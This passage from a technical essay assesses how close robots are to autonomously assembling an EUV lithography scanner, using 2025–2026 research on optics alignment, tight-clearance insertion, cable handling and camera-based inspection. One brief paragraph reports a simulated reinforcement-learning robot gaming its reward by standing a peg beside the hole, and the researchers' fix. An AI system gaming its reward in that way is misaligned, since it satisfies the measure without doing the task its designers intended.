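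So measurement, cleanliness and stability limit the machine more than the arm does, but they limit human workers in the same way. A robot in ASML's halls could use the same interferometers and temperature-controlled air as the technicians, so most of these problems are already solved for the assembly milestone. The robot would still have to stay clean, avoid leaving strain in the parts it bolts down, and respond correctly when a measurement comes out wrong.

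AI has made some progress in diagnosing such faults. ASML (2026) reports that AI identified certain sub-system errors more than 70% faster than before, and as accurately as engineers, in early pilots with Mistral AI. ASML also uses AI to calibrate the EUV light source, which reduces manual trial and error. The diagnostic pilots drew on error logs and service records from machines in use, and a new machine has few of these.

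### Robots that align optics

*AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at MIT tried much of this chain on a laboratory table. A robotic arm built a Michelson interferometer, which uses light to detect tiny movements, from two mirrors, a beam splitter and a camera. The arm placed the parts to within half a millimetre and 0.2 degrees, then picked up a motorised tool and fitted its hexagonal keys into the mirrors' adjustment knobs. The tool turned the knobs until the two beams overlapped. The finished instrument responds to movements more than a thousand times smaller than the arm's placement error.

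In March 2026 the group moved on to a harder task, building a laser cavity. Its two mirrors must be aligned precisely enough for light to bounce between them many times through a crystal. In *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery*, Choi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) describe how they scattered ten components on the table, gave the system a layout and let it build the laser without further help.

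To centre a lens, the robot nudges it by a known distance, sees how far the spot of light moves on a camera, and works out the rest:

next move = −nudge × remaining error ÷ shift of the spot

Suppose a nudge of 0.2 millimetres moves the spot from 1.0 to 0.6 millimetres off target. The spot moved twice as far as the nudge, so removing the remaining 0.6 takes another 0.3 millimetres in the same direction. The robot doesn't need to know its position exactly, because it can measure the remaining error from the light. The lens ended up within 0.074 millimetres of the right place, slightly better than the arm maker's rating of 0.1 millimetres.

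A search algorithm set the angles of the mirrors, using small motors to turn the knobs until two beams came together. It succeeded from all ten starting positions, taking five or six rounds each time. The system could also repair its own work. After the researchers moved the lens by about a centimetre, the robot got the laser running again in all ten trials, in just under three minutes on average. When they turned the mirror knobs at random, it recovered in nine out of ten.

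These are good results for a cheap arm, and they support the idea that feedback can make up for imprecise movement. But the task was much easier than building a scanner. People had already mounted every component in a printed housing with a marker for the cameras and a magnetic base. The tolerances were tens to hundreds of micrometres, and the arm can lift 3.5 kilograms, about a hundredth of the weight of a High-NA mirror. The success rates are for single steps and repairs, not for building the whole laser.

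Industry has started to use robots for this work too. ZEISS says that in its cleanrooms, people adjust frames, lenses and mirrors to less than a micrometre "either manually or with robotic assistance". Robotic assistance could mean that a robot does most of the job or only holds a heavy part steady.

### Scraping, glue and feel

Some precision work still seems to depend on feel. Hand scraping is the best-known example because it survives in machine-tool factories. Workers scrape the guideways that moving parts slide along, so that the surfaces touch evenly and hold oil. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Scrape to the point* says it takes a master craftsman to install such guideways, and manufacturers often use them in grinding machines and other tools that need sub-micrometre precision.

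Manufacturers disagree about whether they still need hand-scraping. Many have given it up because it takes so long, while others insist that no machine can duplicate it, according to Modern Machine Shop's *The Art and Science of Hand-Scraping Ways on CNC Machine Tools*. The Japanese manufacturer Okuma hand-scrapes every machine it builds, Halgrimson writes in a piece that promotes the company. Scraping seems to be optional in many cases, since so many competitors do without it.

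Engineers have also automated scraping, at least in the laboratory. *Design and experimental research of a novel automatic scraping machine* describes a machine that measures a surface, uses a camera to find the places to scrape and cuts them with a small rotating cutter that imitates a hand scraper's marks. The finished workpieces came close to hand-scraped quality and met the standard for a high-precision machine. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Design and Feasibility Test of an Automatic Scraping Robot*, built a robot for the same job, which they call time-consuming and tedious.

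Researchers in Japan already had a camera-guided scraping machine before 2003, and then studied a skilled worker's technique to improve the machine. More than twenty years later, some factories still scrape by hand. Automating a skill on test pieces evidently doesn't mean manufacturers will adopt the automation, and the low volumes that discourage automation at ASML may be part of the reason here too.

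Glue is a harder case, because mistakes with it are difficult to undo. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Graeupner, 2021) lists mirror glueing among the steps ZEISS uses to assemble its optics. Glue shrinks as it hardens and can pull a mirror slightly out of shape. Even without glue, strain can remain in a mirror after someone inserts it into its mount. Soufli and colleagues call this "trapped friction" and warn that it may differ each time.

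An experienced technician might notice that a part hasn't settled properly, lift it out and try again. A robot could do something similar with force sensors in its wrist, though it would have to learn what a bad fit feels like. But nobody can feel a mirror bend by a nanometre, so the technician measures it with an interferometer, which a robot could also use. Feel mainly helps people catch larger mistakes early, before they spend hours on a measurement or damage something expensive.

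Robots can't learn by trial and error on mirrors that take months to make, but they could practise on cheap copies. ZEISS has already used such copies. The slides by Bihr and colleagues show High-NA mirror modules with aluminium dummies in place of the mirrors.

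## Fitting parts, connectors and cables

A part that rests on balls and grooves slides into position as it settles, so a robot can put it down half a millimetre off and still succeed. Pins, plugs and shafts need more accurate placement. Some have to enter a hole only 0.02 millimetres wider than they are, which is less than the repeatability error of a good industrial arm. People do this by feel, many times on every lithography machine. In 2026 several laboratories got robots to do it fairly reliably with rigid parts. Robots are less reliable with flexible cables, and researchers have hardly tested them in the cramped spaces where ASML's technicians do some of their work.

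### Why parts jam

Take a pin 10 millimetres across and a hole with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres. If the hole has a sharp rim, the robot has to centre the pin to within 0.01 millimetres. Many holes have a bevelled rim, which catches a pin that is up to a millimetre or so off and guides it in. But the bevel doesn't keep the pin straight, and the further the pin goes in, the less it can tilt:

largest tilt in radians ≈ clearance ÷ depth

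At a depth of 20 millimetres this pin can tilt by 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees. With a clearance of 0.1 millimetres it could tilt five times as much.

A pin that tilts too far touches the hole at two points on opposite sides. Pushing harder then presses it harder against both points, so friction grows along with the push, as it does with a crooked drawer. Often the robot can free the pin by pushing in a slightly different direction. In the worst case the pin wedges and stays stuck even after the robot lets go. This can happen if it touches at two points while its depth is still less than:

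wedging depth = friction coefficient × pin diameter

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, that is the first 3 millimetres for a 10-millimetre pin. The robot therefore has to straighten the pin at the start, when the gripper and the pin usually block the camera's view of the hole. The pin may also have slipped a little in the gripper, which makes the exact position of its tip uncertain, however precise the robot's arm is.

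### How robots feel their way in

Engineers usually begin by making the arm behave like a soft spring, which they call compliant control:

force = stiffness × distance between the arm's position and its target

*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulates arms with a stiffness of 100 to 300 newtons per metre. At 200 newtons per metre, a one-millimetre error produces a force of 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of four sheets of paper. A stiff industrial arm, at perhaps 500,000 newtons per metre, would press with 50 newtons with an error of only a tenth of a millimetre.

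A soft arm does little damage, but it still has to find the hole. The traditional method is to press lightly and search in a spiral or a grid until the part drops in. *GaP* (2026), a system that generates robot programs from ready-made modules, uses a grid search to plug in USB-C cables. The robot touches the port, marks out candidate positions over one square centimetre and tries them. If the plug moves forward more than 3 millimetres at under 10 newtons, the robot has found the opening. It then pushes with 30 newtons and checks that the plug has gone in more than 6 millimetres.

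Engineers have to design a search like this for each kind of part, so many researchers prefer to let the robot learn. In learning from demonstrations, a person steers the robot through the task dozens or hundreds of times, and a neural network learns which movements go with which camera images. This works well for reaching and grasping but less well once parts touch, because the demonstrations mostly show people succeeding. A small error by the robot can put it in a situation that none of them covered.

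Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the robot make its own mistakes and rewarding it when it succeeds, but the reward needs careful design. When Ma and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for bringing the peg closer to its final position, it sometimes earned reward by standing the peg next to the hole at the right height. They fixed this by giving little reward for downward movement until the peg was in line with the hole.

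Trial and error is slow on a real robot and can break things, so Ma and colleagues trained theirs in simulation. Because simulated friction never quite matches real friction, they varied the friction from one attempt to the next, along with the arm's stiffness and the reported position of the hole. The robot had to learn movements that worked across all these variations.

Touch sensors detect what the camera can't see. Simple ones measure force at the wrist or fingertips. Others film the inside of a soft pad as it deforms against the part, to produce an image of the contact. In *ContactDP* (2026), an arm with a camera and both kinds of touch sensor learned to insert three industrial connectors using a single neural network. The arm can return to a position to within 0.03 millimetres, but that doesn't help much when it's unclear how the plug sits in its fingers.

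### Three experiments with tight holes

In *From Reach to Insert*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick up a metal peg lying somewhere in a five-centimetre square and push it into a matching hole. The robot learned the approach movement from 100 demonstrations for each of five peg shapes. It then practised the insertion by reinforcement learning on the real hardware, typically for half an hour, and a person took over when it got into trouble.

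With a clearance of 0.05 millimetres, the robot trained with touch succeeded in 50 of 75 trials (67%). A version trained without touch succeeded in 39, and one that only imitated people succeeded in none. The imitating robot had succeeded 57 times with a clearance of 1.5 millimetres, so demonstrations were good enough for a loose fit. Touch also reduced the swings in the robot's pushing force from more than 50 newtons to 20, which would matter around delicate optics.

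This robot chooses its movements from camera images, without using touch. During training, the touch readings went only to the "critic", the part of the learning system that rates how promising each move is.

In *ReTac-ACT*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with touch-sensing fingertips on demonstrations alone, using 50 to 100 for each clearance. Their network learns to rely less on the cameras and more on the fingertips as the arm reaches the point of contact. The robot inserted round steel pegs with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres in 80% of trials. ACT and Diffusion Policy, two widely used methods that work from cameras alone, succeeded in 15% and 0%.

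Touch probably accounts for only part of this gap. ACT failed to pick up the peg in 40% of trials and Diffusion Policy in 70%, before touch could have helped much. ACT inserted about a quarter of the pegs it did pick up. Ruan and colleagues also tested versions of their network that kept the touch sensors but lacked one other component. At the loosest clearance, two of these succeeded 5% of the time, while ACT reached 40% without any touch. So touch sensors can lower the success rate if the network combines the signals badly. The samples are also small. If 80% means 16 successes out of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

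Ma and colleagues trained networks only in simulation, then used them to control a real robot arm without further training. With a 0.02-millimetre fit, four shapes and a separate network for each shape, the robot succeeded in 75 of 80 trials. Networks trained without fingertip force data succeeded in 45.

They then trained a network only on a simulated hexagonal peg, with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres, and tested it on eight kinds of real object that were not in its training. These were a USB plug, three types of power plug, a gear that had to mesh with another, and three connectors from electric-car batteries. The network succeeded in 152 of 160 trials (95%), including 59 of 60 with the battery connectors. The 95% does not cover holes with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres, which they tested separately.

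The setup made the task easier for the robot. Each trial started with the object already in its gripper, and people had already guided the arm to the hole by hand to record the position. When the researchers deliberately shifted the recorded position by 2 to 3 millimetres, the robot succeeded in only 11 of 15 trials. The gripper always pointed straight down, so the robot never had to correct a sideways tilt.

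It would be easy to line up 67%, 80% and 95% and see rapid progress, but the robots did different jobs:

| | Meng and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest clearance | 0.05 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.02 mm |
| Success at that clearance | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Shapes | Five | Round only | Four |
| Does the robot pick up the peg? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it finds the hole | Cameras | Cameras | People record the position |
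| Training | Demonstrations, then practice on the real robot | Demonstrations | Simulation |

The highest success rate goes with the smallest clearance, so clearance is probably not what matters most. *From Reach to Insert* and *InsertAnything* come from the same institute in Beijing, share several researchers, and use the same make of arm and fingertip sensor. So the difference between 67% and 94% probably has little to do with hardware. Much of it may come from picking up the peg and finding the hole, which people did for the robot in *InsertAnything*.

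Researchers now have a common test that would let them measure a trend if they all used it. ManipulationNet, a benchmark project, sends laboratories identical pegs and boards made under the supervision of the US standards institute NIST. Ma and colleagues' robot achieved the first perfect score by inserting all 20 pegs, with clearances from 3 down to 0.02 millimetres. The rules allow a person to report the status of the task to the system, but the robot made every insertion itself.

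### Cables that bend

Unlike a peg, a cable sags and twists when a robot picks it up, and its far end may pull on the plug as the robot lines it up.

In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated how well robots could do various jobs, on a five-level scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment" (Rivière and Denain, 2026, *Where Autonomy Works*). The cable task was to connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case so that the computer would start up. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted this, and rated the task "significant limits in lab", the second-lowest level. In one experiment a robot had inserted four types of rigid plug without failing, but it took 27 seconds per plug and the ports were easy to reach.

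The most impressive example comes from a working factory run by CATL, the Chinese battery maker. Its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed. ASML also needs flexible cables fitted in a real product. But a robot on a battery line presumably handles the same few connectors all day, whereas a lithography machine has more than 3,000 cables and ASML finishes about one machine a week. If each cable had one plug to insert, a robot with 99% reliability would leave about 30 bad connections per machine, and it would have to notice and fix them all.

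Later in 2026 the *GaP* robot succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts to plug in USB-C cables, at about 30 seconds each. At that speed, 3,000 plugs would take 25 hours, so slowness is hardly an obstacle to the assembly milestone. Failures are a bigger one. The robot also tried to fill seven ports in a row, five times in ascending order and five times in descending order, and inserted 32 of 35 plugs in each order. The three failures fell in three different runs in ascending order but in a single run in descending order, so six of the ten runs were free of errors. At a success rate of 32 in 35 per plug, we'd expect a little over half to be. A longer job is much less likely to succeed unless the robot can repair its own mistakes.

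Positioning the cable conveniently is often a separate task. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes a robot that plugged a six-connector harness, a bundle of cables, into a NIST test board. This worked only if each connector already hung within five centimetres of its socket, with the cable within 45 degrees of vertical. The researchers concluded that hand-designed methods of this kind don't scale to real factories. Agile Robots' *Robotik Challenge 2025 the solution behind the award* describes two robot arms that, in 2025, threaded cable ends through fixtures and pushed the metal contacts into a connector, guided by markers on the table.

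Simulation could help here as it did with pegs, although a bending cable is harder to simulate. *WireCraft* (2026) provides simulated tasks in which robots can practice inserting connectors, pressing cables into clips and laying them in channels. In some example runs of the insertion task, the simulated robot drops the connector on purpose, so that a robot trained on them can also learn how to recover.

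Industry wants this skill. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran a cable-insertion contest in 2026 with $180,000 in prizes. Intrinsic's *About the challenge* describes cable handling in electronics assembly as manual and repetitive today. The ten best teams ran their software on a real robot at Intrinsic's headquarters. In *Intrinsic AI Challenge*, solo entrant panav reports scoring 286 out of 300 when the software received the exact position of the port and plug. Panav called the real-world evaluation, which didn't provide those positions, "a different animal entirely". Robots in the peg experiments also do much better when they are given the hole's position.

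Epoch AI's rating for cables still seems right, because it concerns cables that are hard to reach and none of these robots worked inside a cramped case. It has become more believable since February that a robot could plug in cables that are easy to reach.

### Screws, furniture and small objects

Epoch AI gave robots its lowest rating, "early research stage", for assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture they hadn't trained on. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove in the screws. Rivière and Denain pointed out that tool use and handling varied parts remained unproven.

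Robots have since made some progress with tools. The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included eight events for robot hands. According to Beijing Daily's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026), a fully autonomous team won the event for assembly with a power screwdriver. Its robot aligned the bit with the screw to within 0.1 millimetres, adjusted the tightening force as it went, and detected and corrected screws that were going in crooked. A robot would need these skills to fasten the 40,000 or so bolts in a lithography machine, at least the ones it could reach. Assembling furniture also requires planning many steps and handling parts of many shapes, which the screwdriver event didn't test. I therefore wouldn't call the furniture rating obsolete, but one of the two gaps behind it has narrowed.

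The remaining rating, for picking up and inserting small objects such as keys and earphones, was also "significant limits in lab". Rivière and Denain found robots that put earphones into their charging case, turned keys in locks and threaded shoelaces, typically three to five times slower than a person. The best figure they give for laces is 83%. Their main complaint was that no robot had been shown to do the same with a key or case it hadn't trained on.

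Ma and colleagues achieved 95% with unfamiliar plugs and gears, which resolves much of that complaint. Insertion alone now probably qualifies for the next level up, "validated in lab", but the full task doesn't yet, because their robot didn't pick up the objects or find the sockets.

### Do robots need a sense of touch like ours?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that humanoid robots will remain clumsy for a long time. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. When researchers numbed people's fingertips, lighting a match took them several times as long, even though they could still see. Brooks argues that AI learned to handle speech and images from huge collections of the right kind of data. Nobody has a comparable collection for touch, or even an agreed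 way to record it, so companies that train humanoids on videos of people at work are leaving out the information that human skill depends on.

Cameras may reduce the need for force sensing. A roboticist who devised a set of household challenges for humanoids included turning a key and spreading peanut butter because they seemed to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he describes how Physical Intelligence did both within months using simple grippers and cameras, with more demonstrations making up for the lack of force sensing.

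They didn't make up for it entirely. Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges. The robot also turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

The peg experiments show more clearly how much touch helps. In a simulated test, Ma and colleagues took a network that had learned to insert round pegs and turned off its force sensing. Its success rate fell from 97% to 96% on round pegs, and from 75% to 41% on L-shaped pegs, which were not in its training. A network trained without force sensing succeeded with L-shaped pegs 4% of the time. Touch seems to matter little for tasks the robot has practiced but a great deal for unfamiliar ones.

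This supports Brooks's claim that touch is important, but it weakens his inference that the data needed is in short supply. The sensor in *InsertAnything* measures force in only three directions, far less information than the 17,000 receptors in a human hand provide, and all the training data came from a simulator. However, contact between rigid metal parts is about the easiest kind to simulate. Brooks's argument remains strongest for work such as feeding a soft hose behind a panel, where a person searches mostly by touch and the contact would be hard to simulate.

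### Grippers and hands

All three peg experiments used simple grippers rather than humanlike hands. A gripper can hold a peg or a plug well enough, and an arm can pick up special tools, as the MIT robot did to turn its mirror knobs. Hands are more useful when a job involves many human tools. Qiao Tianjie, who runs the company that won seven of the eight hand events in Beijing, argues that this versatility is the purpose of a hand.

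Fully autonomous teams won four of those events, including moving beans with tweezers. A student who steered a robot by remote control moved 71 beans in that event and came third. Unless the scoring gave extra credit for autonomy, the winning software handled tweezers better than the student did by remote control. Autonomous teams did not win the cable connection event, which again suggests that cables are harder for software to handle than rigid objects.

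Like the failing elbows, hands that are expensive or wear out would hardly delay the assembly milestone. The supply of tiny gears and motors for the hands matters only when someone wants to build many robots.

### How fast dexterity is improving

Robots can now insert more kinds of parts with less preparation, but they have not become much better at tight clearances. *InsertAnything* lists a 2017 experiment in which a robot learned to put a round peg into a hole with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres, the same as the tightest fit in 2026. That robot learned on real hardware, for one kind of hole. Nine years later, robots can learn in simulation, handle several shapes and insert plugs they have never seen.

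Much of this progress is recent. Epoch AI saw almost no evidence in February 2026 that precise insertion carried over to new objects, and strong evidence appeared before the end of the year. The household challenges lasted only months. Because laboratories have used different tests, nobody can turn this into a reliable annual rate. If the pace of 2026 continues, robots could plausibly insert most reachable plugs and pins with high reliability within a few years. That estimate doesn't extend to the rest of the handwork in ASML's halls, much of which these robots haven't tried:

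| Factory task | Closest result | Still untried in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Close fitting | 75 of 80 pegs at 0.02 mm (Ma and colleagues) | Parts weighing hundreds of kilograms, and holes that face sideways or down |
| Plugging in cables | 121 of 130 USB-C plugs (*GaP*) | Sockets hidden behind other parts |
| Routing cables and hoses | Cable ends threaded through fixtures on a table (Agile Robots) | Metres of stiff hose and ducting in a crowded cabin |
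| Fastening | Screws driven with a power tool (Beijing Daily) | Hundreds of bolts in a set order, some of them barely within reach |
| Vacuum seals | None | Seating a seal without scratching it or leaving dust behind |
| Taking things apart | USB-C plugs wiggled out of their ports (*GaP*) | Freeing a stuck part without damaging its neighbours |

Several of these tasks are untried mainly because they are awkward to set up in a university laboratory. A mock-up of one scanner cabin, with real hoses and a few hundred cables, would let researchers test most of them at once and would cost very little compared with a $200 million machine.

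## Finding, measuring and inspecting parts by camera

The robot that inserted 95% of unfamiliar plugs and gears relied on people to record beforehand where each socket was. Without those records, a camera would have to find the socket. Cameras can find a part and its orientation, measure it, and check the work done on it. Robots have become good at finding parts, at least with several cameras, and dedicated instruments have long measured better than people can. Checking the work is the weakest of these skills, and a robot crew that has to find its own mistakes depends heavily on it.

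### From an image to a position

A part's pose is its position and orientation, described by six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Before estimating the pose, a neural network usually finds the part in the image and outlines it. Many systems then use render-and-compare, in which software draws the part from its 3D design file in a guessed pose, compares the drawing with the photograph and corrects the guess.

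Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WAPR*, describe a version that needs only 12 starting guesses, because their network can correct a guess that is up to 90 degrees off. It corrects each guess twice, keeps the best four, corrects those three more times and picks the best one, all in under a second per image. They trained it on about two million computer-generated images. Symmetrical parts can look the same in different poses, as a hexagonal nut does after a sixth of a turn, so the training had to treat such poses as equivalent. Otherwise, the network would have learned from contradictory answers.

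This gives the pose relative to the camera, but the robot needs it relative to its arm. The two are linked like this, where × means applying one shift and rotation after another:

part relative to arm = camera relative to arm × part relative to camera

Engineers find the camera's position and angle, or pose, by hand-eye calibration. The arm moves a patterned target to many known positions in front of the camera, and software works out the camera pose that fits all the images. If the camera is mounted on the wrist, its pose changes with every movement. *Novel View Synthesis with Neural Radiance Fields for Industrial Robot Applications* (2024) describes the usual calculation, which uses the joint angles to find the arm's pose and then uses that to find the camera's. A calibration error carries over into every later estimate. If the camera's angle is wrong by 0.1 degrees, a part half a metre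 away will seem to be almost a millimetre from its true position.

### What a pixel is worth

If a camera covers 200 millimetres with 4,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.05 millimetres. The edge of a part usually falls partway across a pixel and turns it grey, and software can estimate the edge's position from the shade. With good lighting, this interpolation can be accurate to perhaps a tenth of a pixel, or 0.005 millimetres. That seems accurate enough even for a pin with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres.

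A single camera measures distance less precisely than sideways position. When the camera is half a metre above a part 50 millimetres long, the part covers 1,000 pixels, so each pixel corresponds to 0.05 millimetres sideways. Raising the part by a millimetre makes it only about two pixels longer in the image, so each pixel corresponds to half a millimetre of height, which is ten times coarser. A second camera looking from the side largely solves this.

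Small errors in angle matter most for long parts:

error at the far end ≈ length × angle error in radians

An angular error of 0.1 degrees moves the far end of a 200-millimetre part by 0.35 millimetres, or seven pixels. Such an error is easy to make when a gripper covers most of the part. If only 20 millimetres are visible, misjudging the position of one end of that stretch by 0.035 millimetres, less than a pixel, produces this error. A close-fitting pin can jam at an even smaller angle.

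The arm also adds errors. In *MCFR* (2026), an arm accurate to about 0.1 millimetres handles circuit-board connectors that tolerate a misalignment of about 0.2 millimetres. The arm's error alone would use up half the tolerance. But the arm is repeatable to 0.03 millimetres, so the robot photographs the connector in its gripper, compares the image with one from another grasp, and corrects for the difference. Errors that are the same both times cancel out.

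A second camera check after grasping is useful because parts shift when a gripper closes on them. In *Force-Based Offset Estimation for Keyed Peg-in-Hole Assembly Using Local Gaussian Process Regression* (2026), this check raised the insertion success rate from 67% to 87%. Force readings then helped estimate the remaining offset. In the last fraction of a millimetre, the gripper and the part block the camera's view, so the robot has to rely on touch.

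Factories measure a part's dimensions with fixed machines that touch it with a fine probe, or with interferometers if the part is a mirror, rather than with a camera on a moving arm, which is unsuitable for this. These instruments already run largely by themselves, so the robot would mainly have to load the part without scratching it. Measurement therefore adds little to the difficulty of the assembly milestone.

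### How fast pose estimation is improving

Researchers have compared their methods on a common benchmark, BOP, since 2017. Its score is the share of objects a method locates correctly, averaged over several tolerances and given here out of 100. In the harder version, the objects are new to the software, which gets their 3D models and five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from Wang and colleagues.

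| Method | Year | Average of seven tests | ITODD, the test with industrial parts | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenFlow | 2023 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 35 |
| FreeZeV2.1 | 2024 | 82.1 | 74.2 | 25 |
| WAPR | 2026 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 51 |
| Co-op (fast) | 2024 | 75.9 | 60.0 | 0.8 |
| WAPR (fast) | 2026 | 80.6 | 70.5 | 0.7 |

The gap to a perfect score shrank from 33 points to 18 in one year, but only to 15.5 over about the next two years. Progress on industrial parts has slowed less, especially for the fast methods, which gained ten points between 2024 and 2026.

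Software now also handles unfamiliar objects almost as well as it handled familiar ones in 2023. The best score with objects the software had trained on rose from 56.9 in 2017 to 85.6 in 2023, and WAPR now scores within about a point of that with objects it wasn't trained on. This would help ASML, which redesigns its scanners every few years. The weak step in 2024 was detecting the object. On a separate test of detection alone, the best method scored 52 with unfamiliar objects and 80 with familiar ones.

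These scores are hard to convert to millimetres because the tolerances usually grow with the size of the object. *PVRA* (2026), which estimates the poses of parts during assembly, reports results at a tolerance of 15% of the part's diameter. For an average part in its tests, that is 7 to 8 millimetres, which is far too loose for fitting parts together.

A bin-picking contest in 2025 used fixed tolerances of 2 to 20 millimetres instead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*, describe the entries that came first and third. On one set of industrial parts, their more precise method scored 85.5 by BOP's usual measures, 66.9 with tolerances in millimetres and 58.1 under the contest's own rules. The organisers didn't think the recorded reference positions were accurate enough for judging errors this small, so they fixed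 parts rigidly to a gripper, moved the arm and checked how well the estimates agreed with one another.

In the final round, a real robot had to pick up parts and put them down. A method that had scored 31 in the previous round won, while one that had scored 54 came third. Huang and colleagues think the winner did better because it overlooked fewer parts and grasping didn't require great accuracy. A robot can work from a rough first estimate if it looks again after grasping, but it can't pick up a part it hasn't detected. The team still concludes that neither method is accurate or fast enough for industrial use.

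### Shiny, transparent and hidden parts

Bare metal is difficult because its highlights move when the camera moves, so the same part can look quite different from two sides. Cameras that measure depth often fail on reflective surfaces and on glass. Using several ordinary cameras helps a great deal, as Šárová Mikeštíková, Fourmy and colleagues (2025) found in *AlignPose*. Their software looks for the one pose that fits all the images at once, without training on the particular object. They compared it with estimates from single images, using a stricter BOP score that also penalises false detections:

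| Objects | One view | Several views combined |
|---|---|---|
| Household glass | 71.4 | 92.8 |
| Household metal, such as cutlery | 19.0 | 46.5 |
| Industrial parts, IPD test | 31.4 | 79.8 |
| Industrial parts, XYZ-IBD test | 32.5 | 66.5 |
| Industrial parts, ITODD-MV test | 41.2 | 76.8 |

Glass is apparently no longer the main problem, but shiny cutlery still is. Scores are higher when the software is allowed to train on the industrial parts beforehand. On BOP's leaderboard for the three industrial tests, the best result rose from 79.8 in June 2025 to 84.1 in October, both with several views. The best result from a single view was 77.0. The October leader took over six minutes per image, which is far too slow for a car production line but acceptable for the assembly milestone, where speed doesn't count.

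The leader did worst on XYZ-IBD, scoring 76.5 compared with 92.3 on IPD. According to *BioDet* (2025), XYZ-IBD shows 15 kinds of metal part piled at random in bins, where they hide one another. ASML could avoid the piles by delivering parts in trays with a fixed slot for each. Sockets and bolts that disappear behind other parts as the machine fills up would be harder to avoid. BOP leaves out objects with less than a tenth of their surface visible, so its scores don't measure how well software finds them. A robot would have to reach in with a small camera, or work from the design file and its sense of touch.

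### Checking the work

Electronics factories already check circuit boards by automated optical inspection. A fixed camera photographs each board under controlled lighting, and software compares the picture with one of a good board or checks it against rules, such as how wide a solder joint should be. Newer systems learn from many pictures of good boards and flag any differences. This works well because thousands of identical boards pass the camera in the same position, but ASML builds far fewer scanners, and a robot would photograph each connection from a slightly different angle.

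Inspection also has to balance missed faults against false alarms. Suppose a robot has left 30 bad connections among 3,000, and a camera check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The camera misses one or two bad connections, and the robot rechecks about 60 good ones. This would be tolerable, since the recheck might only be a gentle tug, and an electrical test could find most of the faults the camera missed.

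General vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, might remove the need to program each check separately. Google's newest for robots is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026) announced in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it plans the steps, passes them to a second model that controls the arms, follows progress on video and retries steps that fail. It can do this for tasks that take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Much of ASML's work follows written procedures, so a model that could read a procedure and confirm each step on camera would be very useful.

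The model's judgement of progress is still rough. In Google's own tests, listed by the developer guide Agentpedia, it correctly identified which of five stages of completion a video frame showed 57.4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. It did much better at finding the moment when a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. Neither test measures exactly how often it notices a failed step. Agentpedia advises developers never to rely on a single visual judgement when the consequences are serious, and to confirm it with a force or position sensor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property.

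The ability to read instruments has improved fastest. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the version of the model released in April read gauges and similar instruments correctly 93% of the time, up from 23% for the previous version. The model zooms in, marks the needle and the scale, and runs a short program to calculate the reading. If the needle is 30% of the way from 4 to 6 bar, the program returns 4.6. One wrong reading in 14 is too many for a leak test, but most modern test equipment can send its readings directly to a computer.

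### Dirt, cracks and unfamiliar faults

A hairline crack 0.005 millimetres wide is only a tenth of a pixel wide in the 200-millimetre view. To make it a few pixels wide, the camera would have to zoom in until each pixel covered about 0.002 millimetres, and the view would then be only 8 millimetres across. Photographing a 200-millimetre square would take 625 pictures, and the camera would have to refocus wherever the surface wasn't flat. This is practical for one mirror mount but very slow for every surface in a scanner.

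Particles can be easier to find than cracks. Light that strikes a polished surface at a shallow angle makes even a grain smaller than a pixel show up as a bright dot. On a machined surface, the tool marks light up too and hide the grain. A thin film of grease may not show at all. People can't see most of this contamination either, so technicians rely on gloves, cleaning procedures and particle counters, which a robot crew could use too.

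People probably keep a larger advantage in spotting faults that nobody has described in advance. A technician who sees a hose resting against a sharp edge understands that it will wear through, even if no procedure mentions it. Software that learns from good examples might flag the hose as unusual, but it would also flag every harmless change in a new design. A vision-language model has the general knowledge to tell such a fault from a harmless change. The tests that Graesser and Xu report cover pointing, counting, reading instruments and recognising finished tasks, so they don't show how often a model would notice the hose without a prompt.

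The consequences of missing a fault depend on the fault. A leak test will eventually reveal a badly seated hose, so overlooking it delays the robots by only weeks. A fingerprint-sized smear on a mirror that took months to polish could be permanent, so robots that handle mirrors will have to avoid such damage rather than rely on spotting it afterwards.

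## Working for weeks without help

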